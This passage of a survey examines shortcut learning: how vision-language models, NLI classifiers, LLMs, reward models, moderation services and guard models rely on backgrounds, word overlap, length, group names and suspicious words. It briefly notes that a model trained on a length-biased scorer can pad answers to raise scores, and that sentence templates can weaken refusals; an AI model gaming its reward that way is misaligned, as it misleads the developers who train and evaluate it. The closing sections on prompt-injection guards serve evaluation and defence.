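In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five models of this type on Waterbirds. The models averaged 84.1% accuracy overall and 36.7% on the worst group. None had trained on the dataset, so they could not have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from its 95-to-5 split. Ye and colleagues suggest that the models learned it from captions, which usually name the bird but not the land behind it. A model trained on many such images and captions may associate the word "landbird" with land.

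The wording of the descriptions also matters. When the researchers chose, for each picture, the wording that best separated the labels, average worst-group accuracy rose to 44.9%. For one version of CLIP, it rose from 27.5% to 46.0%. Some of the errors may therefore come from a poor match between the model and the phrase, rather than from the background alone.

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, have a related problem. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how objects that often appear together affect these models' answers. Fire hydrants, for example, usually appear on streets. Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, the model was seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in a random picture.

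SpurLens automates this kind of comparison. For each target object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they contain each one. The researchers then ask the model, in three wordings, whether the target appears in the top and bottom 50 or 100 photographs of each ranking. They do this once with photographs that contain the target and once with photographs that don't, and each time keep the cue that makes the largest difference to the model's answers. The results below are for COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

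| Model | Target recognised, cue present | Target recognised, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The models' miss rates were 10 to 20 percentage points higher without the cue, and they reported absent objects roughly 5 to 23 times as often when the cue was present. The newest of the five models, Qwen3.5 (February 2026), had the smallest gaps on COCO but the highest rate of false reports on a set of ImageNet pictures with the cue, 18.8%. The four open models have 7 to 11 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

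These figures are for the strongest cue SpurLens found for each object, and a typical cue would have less effect. Picking the largest of many differences also exaggerates it somewhat, although Hosseini and colleagues compared the gaps with a random baseline and found that chance did not explain them. A harder problem is that the comparison uses different photographs with and without the cue, and these may differ in other ways. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, might also be smaller or partly hidden.

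Another of their tests avoids part of this problem by withholding the patches that contain the object and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. Qwen2-VL still classified the object as present in 35.3% of the COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Pictures with missing pieces are unusual inputs for models, and the outline of the gap may reveal what the object was, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either alone.

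When the researchers used the prompt to warn three open models about the strongest cue by name, the gap in recognition grew slightly for two and shrank slightly for the third. They also trained simple classifiers on the output of an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model to use. These classifiers had an average gap of about 6 percentage points, close to that of the full Qwen2-VL on the same type of pictures, so at least some of the reliance on surface cues seems to arise before the language model is involved.

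### Does lower accuracy prove reliance on the background?

The CounterAnimal benchmark tests CLIP on photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. It divides 45 kinds of animal into "easy" and "hard" sets of photographs, based on how accurately CLIP classifies them. One version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. This suggests that CLIP relies on the usual background and makes more errors without it.

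Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that reading in *Concept Regions Matter*, because the animals in the hard set may also be in unusual poses, further away or easier to confuse with another species. They grouped similar patches of each picture, hid one group at a time from CLIP, and measured how much worse the picture then matched the predicted label. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal.

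By this measure, the background accounted for 6.2% of errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set. As a share of all pictures, these errors rose from about 2.0% to 3.4%, an increase equal to roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. Most of the errors on CounterAnimal (60.4%) were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

Agarwal and colleagues are right that a drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause, but their measure probably misses some reliance on backgrounds. Suppose a model recognises polar bears partly by the snow. If the snow is missing and the model answers "brown bear", the patches that support that answer may all be on the bear, so the method would attribute the error to the animal rather than the missing background. A background could also decide between two similar species even when most of the evidence comes from the animal. The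 error count also excludes correct answers that depend on the background, though the researchers give one example, a water ouzel that CLIP identified from the surrounding water.

Their alternative benchmark, COVAR, changes the background more directly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. Accuracy for the same version of CLIP fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, with losses ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. The share of errors that the researchers traced to the background rose to 15.6%. Comparing edited versions of the same photograph gives better evidence than comparing unrelated pictures, although the editing model may also have altered the object or left artefacts.

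COVAR also changes the size, angle and position of the objects. Shrinking them had the largest effect on reliance on the background. For one large CLIP-type model, accuracy was 62.2% with the new backgrounds and 32.6% when the objects were also smaller, while the background's share of the errors rose from 15.7% to 30.2%. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy slightly more, to 30.3%, but the background's share of the errors was only 17.1%. The two failures would have looked alike from accuracy alone. The effect of size fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that take up more of the picture.

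Larger models were generally more accurate on COVAR, but the background still accounted for about 30% of their errors on small objects. The size of the patches into which a model divides an image made more difference. In two models trained on the same data, the background accounted for 50.7% of errors on small objects when patches were 32 pixels wide and 30.5% when they were 16 pixels wide.

### Writing inside the picture

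Writing in a picture can also be a surface cue. The side markers on the X-rays helped to identify the hospital, and a photographer's signature can indicate which pictures show waterbirds. A network can use such marks without reading them, by recognising what they look like or where they appear.

Training on captions further encourages models to use writing in images, because the words on a shop sign or a product often appear in the caption too. Recognising them helps the model match the picture with its text. The model may then label an object by the words written on it, even if they name something else. Researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness a typographic attack.

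Writing in an image is sometimes relevant to its label, however. The words on a meme may make it hateful, so a moderation classifier has to use their meaning alongside the image, without letting a single word decide the label. COVAR varies an object's setting, size and angle but not the writing on it, so its results can't show how often models let a single word decide. A direct test would use counterfactual pairs, which are two copies of a picture that differ only in the writing.

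## Which surface cues do text classifiers rely on?

Much of the evidence on text comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relationship between them. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Researchers adopted NLI as a test of language understanding because choosing the right label seems to require knowing what both sentences mean.

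*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a dataset of about 433,000 sentence pairs. The premises came from ten kinds of English, including government reports, travel guides, phone calls and fiction. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Given "Met my first girlfriend that way", one worker wrote the contradiction "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later".

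Four other workers then relabelled each pair in the development and test sets, and individual labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, and the shortcuts come from how the workers wrote their sentences.

### Clues in the second sentence

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 53.9% of pairs in MNLI and 67.0% in SNLI, an older dataset built from photo captions, even though a hypothesis without its premise should reveal little about the label. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

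The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had habits that left clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts. To contradict a premise, they often negated it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. To write an entailment, they made the premise more general, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail that the premise didn't mention. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral.

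Some of these clues predict the label perfectly when they appear. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that the phrase "nobody is" always appeared with the contradiction label. But each clue covers few sentences. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI appeared in more than 7.6% of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many such clues.

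Counterexamples are also scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counted only 1,521 entailments with a negation word among the 206,175 pairs in one MNLI training set, or 0.7% of the pairs. These pairs are counterexamples in the same way as the images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers that read both sentences also use the clues. They called a test pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier labeled it correctly and "hard" if it didn't. The best of three models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The gap probably slightly overstates how much the model relies on the clues, since hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too. Its score on the hard pairs also shows that it had learned more than the clues, which tend to point to the wrong label on those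 pairs.

The problem extends beyond NLI. *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey by Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), describes models that did well at argument reasoning and reading comprehension with part of the input missing, and others that answered correctly when the words of a passage were scrambled.

### HANS and word overlap

Workers also wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model can therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis and premise share words.

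McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three versions of this rule and built a test set, HANS, on which each of them fails half the time:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
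- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Few training pairs in MNLI contradict these rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a second shortcut about negation to handle those pairs and still use the overlap rule for the rest.

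HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Each pair has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, and all four scored at least 93% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. The table shows their scores on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
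|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical parse) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT (pretrained transformer) | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The sentences are somewhat difficult for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whichever answer was correct, so they don't seem to have used the models' rule.

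These shortcuts come mostly from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI didn't fall. Because the added pairs came from the same templates as the test, the researchers also tried leaving some templates out of training. BERT then correctly classified several kinds of sentence that it hadn't seen. But when the only passives in the added pairs had the opposite label, it got every misleading passive sentence wrong, which suggests that it had learned a new shortcut about passives.

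### What holds for large language models

BERT is far behind current systems. Large language models usually label text by following an instruction, without training on thousands of labelled pairs, so they have less opportunity to learn one dataset's cues. But their pretraining data may include the dataset itself.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models by deleting whole classes of words, such as all the nouns, which leaves many pairs hard or impossible for a person to label. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

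R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and about 72.5% without nouns, keeping 70% of its advantage over guessing (R = 70). On ANLI, whose writers were asked to fool strong models, it scored 61.6% on intact pairs and about 39% without nouns (R = 19), not far above guessing. Every model that answered directly kept more of its advantage on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but its figures come from only 400 pairs per task.

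Raw accuracy can be misleading here because models tend to favour one answer when the text is damaged. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs. Its R was 22 based on raw accuracy but 49 after correcting for this preference, so the model still had information that its answers did not reflect.

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, some imitating MNLI's style and others avoiding its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less of it on the MNLI-style pairs (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%).

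The reversal is good evidence that small words carried the clues, and memorisation can't explain it. But the two sets also differed in other ways. For example, the cue-free hypotheses were longer, and most pairs had been checked by only one volunteer.

The models scored 93–98% on intact pairs with no cues, so they can draw the inference without them. The experiment shows that they can rely on cues when the content is damaged. Like other suppression tests, it doesn't show whether they follow the content or the cues when the two conflict.

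Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran conflict tests on older language models in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* GPT-4 scored 100% on HANS pairs with misleading overlap, 73.5% on misleading subsequences and 80.0% on misleading constituents. Its accuracy on MNLI pairs fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added a true but irrelevant clause, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses.

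Negation probably explains only part of that drop. Odd text seems to hurt performance by itself, because GPT-4 also fell to 67.4% when the researchers padded pairs with phrases like "red is red". Some of the added clauses, such as "nothing comes from nothing", are also debatable, so a strict reader might change the label.

Negation still causes errors in more recent work. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

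### Cues from examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a language model what they want. The model's parameters don't change, but the examples act a little like a training set and could carry shortcuts of their own. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. Early experiments used simple triggers, such as letters or signs.

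Yuan and colleagues used ordinary MNLI pairs instead. They gave each model the HANS pairs with no examples, then with three randomly chosen MNLI examples in the prompt. These are the results for word overlap:

| Model | Overlap helps, no examples | Overlap helps, three examples | Overlap misleads, no examples | Overlap misleads, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 38.7% |
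| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9% | 100.0% | 40.7% | 3.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 76.9% | 66.5% | 40.0% | 75.3% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4% | 100.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

The examples pushed three of these models towards "entailment", left GPT-4 almost unchanged and pushed the smallest LLaMA2 model away from that answer. ChatGLM3-6B may have been giving the same answer regardless of the pair, since with examples it scored 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, close to chance. That doesn't explain the shift in GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. A developer who tested it only on ordinary pairs would have kept the examples and made the model rely more on the shortcut.

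Three examples can hardly establish a statistical link between overlap and entailment. They more likely brought out an association the model already had, or shifted its preference between answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that five examples without nouns didn't help models label other pairs without nouns, which also suggests that models learn little that is new from a handful of examples.

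Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases. When the examples included worked reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo recovered to 75.3% on misleading overlap but scored only 22.0% on misleading constituents.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Their overlap results support this for the LLaMA2 family when the prompt contains examples. Accuracy on misleading pairs then fell from 75.3% for the smallest model to 48.5% for the middle one and 3.6% for the largest. Without examples, all three scored between 40% and 43%. GPT-4's results also make it hard to generalize about size.

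### Sentence structure as a cue

A model can also rely on grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of word types such as adverb, verb, noun. If training questions about geography tend to share a template, a model may associate it with geography and answer accordingly. In their example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning.

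To test this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 sentences that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, saying only that the two things were associated, so that it wouldn't reveal the subject. They then changed the words, or used a template from a different subject area, and measured how often the model completed the pair correctly. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

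| Wording | Template from the same subject area | Template from another subject area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half with a new template, which probably would have had little effect if the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same. But accuracy collapsed with random words, so structure alone wasn't enough. The smaller models showed similar drops in accuracy between subject areas, from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%.

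This experiment shows that language models can learn the association. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because the researchers gave each relation a single template, which made the correlation perfect.

Existing models were tested on tasks from a public instruction-training collection. On a sentiment task reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% on familiar templates to 48% on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was 33% on both.

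These drops show that the models are sensitive to phrasing, but they don't show that subject area is the cause. Shaib and colleagues couldn't observe which templates were familiar, so they counted a template as familiar for a given item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A template that failed once will probably fail again with synonyms, whatever the reason. The researchers tested no reasoning models, and they call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they don't know what those models were trained on.

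They also found that reliance on sentence structure can weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Length and formatting in scored answers

Developers often use one model to score another's answers, and the scorer could use length or tidy formatting as a stand-in for quality. The scorer may be a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred and then use to train a language model further. It may also be a language model that acts as an automated judge, grading or comparing answers.

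*UNMASK* looked for surface cues in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers in six categories. It used odds ratios to compare how often simple features, such as exceeding a certain length or containing many list items, appeared in preferred and rejected answers. An odds ratio of 2 means, for example, that if half of the answers in one group have a feature, two-thirds of those in the other group do.

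The cues varied by category. In Focus, nine of the ten strongest features concerned form rather than particular words, and length and formatting were mostly associated with rejected answers. In Ties, which was meant to be neutral, length had an odds ratio of 2.0. Markdown headings were a cue in Factuality, and a teacher-like opening was a cue in Math. In Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidate features passed the statistical checks.

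*UNMASK* links these results to earlier reports that reward models favour longer answers and particular formats. The paper itself analyses the preference data but no reward model or judge, so these features are only candidate cues.

Length can also be a legitimate sign of quality. A proof with all its steps is longer than one with gaps, and an answer to all three parts of a question is usually longer than an answer to one. A correlation between length and preference therefore doesn't prove a shortcut. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in the Safety category, but that doesn't prove a shortcut either, because refusal is the right answer to some requests.

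Counterfactual pairs would show whether a scorer rewards length itself or better content that happens to be longer. The scorer is rewarding length if an answer's score rises when someone pads it with repetition, and content if the score rises only when the added text answers more of the question. Formatting is harder to judge because headings can make a long answer easier to read, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether readability should count.

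A scorer's weak preference for longer answers may do little harm when it only ranks existing answers. The preference becomes more serious when developers train a language model on the scores, because the model can easily raise them by padding its answers. Length would then stop indicating quality, much as a keyword stops indicating harmful posts once people learn to avoid it.

### Does stronger pretraining remove these cues?

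Stronger pretraining seems to stop models from relying on some cues but not others. *UNMASK* compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 52.4% overall on HANS and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. The researchers then edited individual cues out of sentence pairs to see whether the models' predictions changed. Of ten cues found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The three that only BERT used were all signs of contradiction.

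On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which words for demographic groups correlate with toxicity, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, slightly lower than BERT's 59.0%. One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model a lot about word order, which it needs to classify the HANS pairs correctly, but may do less to stop it from learning a link between group names and toxicity from the labels it trains on later.

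Making a model larger doesn't necessarily reduce its reliance on surface cues either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared versions of OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger one was better at the task itself, scoring 10 points higher on intact ANLI pairs. But when nouns were removed from MNLI pairs, the two kept almost the same share of their advantage, 68% and 70%.

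## When do moderation classifiers react to words instead of meaning?

A moderation classifier that relies on vocabulary flags harmless posts that contain alarming words and passes hostile posts that contain none. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), a study of implicit hate speech, has an example of each. In the harmless post, a gamer swears while praising another player, whom he calls a maniac. In the hostile one, someone remarks that a woman who rose so quickly at work must know how to communicate with male bosses. Lowering the decision threshold far enough to catch the hostile post would make a word-based classifier even more likely to flag the harmless one.

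Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They report in *Lost in Moderation* that the services frequently relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too much counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech and often repeat its wording. All five also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, although OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the rest. The models whose providers gave a date were from 2023, so newer versions may behave differently.

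### How group names came to count as toxic

Dixon and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers' reliance on group names in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The classifiers were built to detect toxic comments, meaning comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. People who attack a group usually name it, so group names can turn up more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones.

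Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 training comments are toxic, and a group's name appears in 2% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. The name then appears in 200 toxic comments and 450 harmless ones, so 31% of the comments that mention the group are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier that learns this association will tend to give a higher toxicity score to any comment that mentions the group, including one in which someone introduces themselves as a member.

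The CivilComments dataset lets researchers measure whether a classifier reacts to the mention of a group instead of a comment's meaning, because each comment is labeled for both its toxicity and the groups it mentions. Researchers can calculate accuracy separately for the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each group, and the lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. The text classifier that Li and colleagues trained had a worst-group accuracy far below its average accuracy.

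An auditor needs the false positive and false negative rates for each group as well as the worst-group figure, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. The worst group may consist of harmless comments that the classifier flags because they name a group of people, or of toxic comments that it passes.

Dialect can act as a cue in the same way. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than features of what the paper calls White-aligned English did. Classifiers trained on data labeled this way flag posts in African American English more often.

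An annotator who doesn't know a dialect may mistake a friendly phrase for an insult, and the classifier then learns the mistake. An in-distribution test won't reveal this, because its labels contain the same mistake. Narrow sampling can also add cues for the classifier to exploit. Hartmann and colleagues mention a collection of hateful tweets in which one author wrote most of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising that person's habits.

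### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves to express pride or friendship. The word is the same as in an attack but the meaning is different, so reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a classifier relies on the word instead of its meaning.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, compared community members' judgements with scores from Perspective API, Google's widely used service for rating how toxic text is. They selected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur that they call the f-word, and the b-word, a slur against women. Twenty-one annotators each judged posts containing a slur that their community has reclaimed. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if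 the author didn't.

The researchers then compared each post's "identity attack" score from Perspective with the share of annotators who would report the post. Both run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average gap between them.

| Slur | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective scored posts containing the n-word much as the annotators would judge them if an outsider had written them, and very differently from how they would judge them if a member of the group had. None of these posts scored below 0.40.

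Missing information explains some of the large gaps. Perspective's only input is the text, and it gives each post one score, which can't match two different sets of judgements. But missing information doesn't explain the gap for a post about smoking that used the f-slur as British slang for cigarettes. The rest of the sentence made that meaning clear, so a classifier that used the whole sentence should have given the post a low score.

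The gaps also include sampling error, since only six to nine people judged the posts for each slur. If a community were evenly divided over a post and a classifier correctly scored it 0.5, the share among six randomly chosen members would differ from that score by 0.16 on average. Sampling error could therefore explain most of a gap of 0.14, but not most of a gap of 0.42. The posts also weren't typical, because the researchers chose ones that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic.

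As Google retires Perspective, platforms are turning to language models that apply a policy written in ordinary language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight such systems on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Llama model trained on chat logs), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). All eight are older than the leading models of late 2026.

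Each system had to decide whether the slur in a post was reclaimed or derogatory. Where a system could only flag content, the researchers counted a flag as "derogatory". They took the annotators' majority answer as correct and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the three slurs together, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and never exceeded 0.04. The majority judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

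WildGuard, built to judge requests to a chatbot, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. This shows what could happen if a platform used it to moderate posts, but not that it fails at its intended job. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt moved labels closer to the annotators' judgements for four systems, but not for Llama 3.1 or the model trained on chat logs. The models also copied the definitions' vocabulary into their explanations, whichever label they assigned. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

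The researchers gave ShieldGemma a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Its average predicted probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general shift towards leniency, which would work much like raising the decision threshold. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests the statement may have helped ShieldGemma distinguish them slightly better from derogatory ones, but the statement would also let more derogatory posts through.

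### When annotators disagree

We can call one of these decisions an error only if we know the right answer, and the annotators often disagreed about it. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than random, and 0.80 is generally considered high. Alpha did not exceed 0.33 for any question about any slur.

Alpha was −0.025 for whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed at all, so the annotators agreed no more than random labeling would predict. Chance and Chang later treated the majority answer to this question as correct. No classifier could reliably match labels like these, so a kappa near zero for the n-word is weak evidence against the systems.

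The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the models didn't mention the author. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. The prompt with definitions included the assumption, so any improvement could come from the assumption, the definitions or both.

These objections don't undermine WildGuard's result, because a system that flags nearly every post containing a slur isn't distinguishing between uses of it, whichever labels are right. For less extreme results, an auditor could count errors only on posts where the annotators were unanimous, but they were unanimous about reclamation on only 11–13% of the posts, or fewer than 40 of the 300.

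### Suspicious words and guard models

Guard models, which screen a language model's prompts and answers, can also react to vocabulary. Many developers want to block prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of such attacks. The researchers ranked words by frequency in known attacks and, separately, in ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. They removed unsuitable words and had language models write harmless prompts containing the rest.

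*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing guards and its own generative guard on NotInject. The table shows how many harmless prompts each existing guard flagged, out of 113 in each column.

| Guard | One suspicious word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
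| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers' own guard also flagged none.

Granite's increase is probably real. If the number of suspicious words made no difference, its 14 mistakes in the first and last columns would split this unevenly only about one time in a hundred. The other increases are much less certain. Qwen3Guard's four mistakes in those columns would all fall in the same column about one time in eight by chance. A guard with no mistakes could still have the problem, because a guard that wrongly flags 2.6% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 113 of them.

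The prompts in each column may also differ in more than the number of suspicious words. Counterfactual pairs, made by adding one suspicious word at a time to the same prompt, would test the effect of the words more directly.

Lek and colleagues might have found fewer false positives if they had run Qwen3Guard with a more lenient setting. The model can label content safe, controversial or unsafe, as Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLiGuard*. Lek and colleagues used its "strict" mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe.

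A guard can also avoid false positives by flagging very little, so the next table shows two measures for each guard. The first is the share of prompts it flagged on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A typical one might ask how to kill a mosquito. The second is its F1 on six test sets that mix harmful and harmless content. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100.

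| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma had few false positives, but its F1 was only 35.7. Several guards that made almost no mistakes on NotInject flagged about a fifth of the harmless prompts in PHTest. NotInject uses words typical of prompt injection, and a guard trained mainly to detect violence or hate may not have learned to react to them. A good result on one list of suspicious words is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

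Lek and colleagues also tested 250 counterfactual pairs, each with the same safe answer attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the answer. The unsafe prompt raised the share of flagged answers by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3, but by less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and answers. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the NotInject counts because only the prompt differed within each pair.

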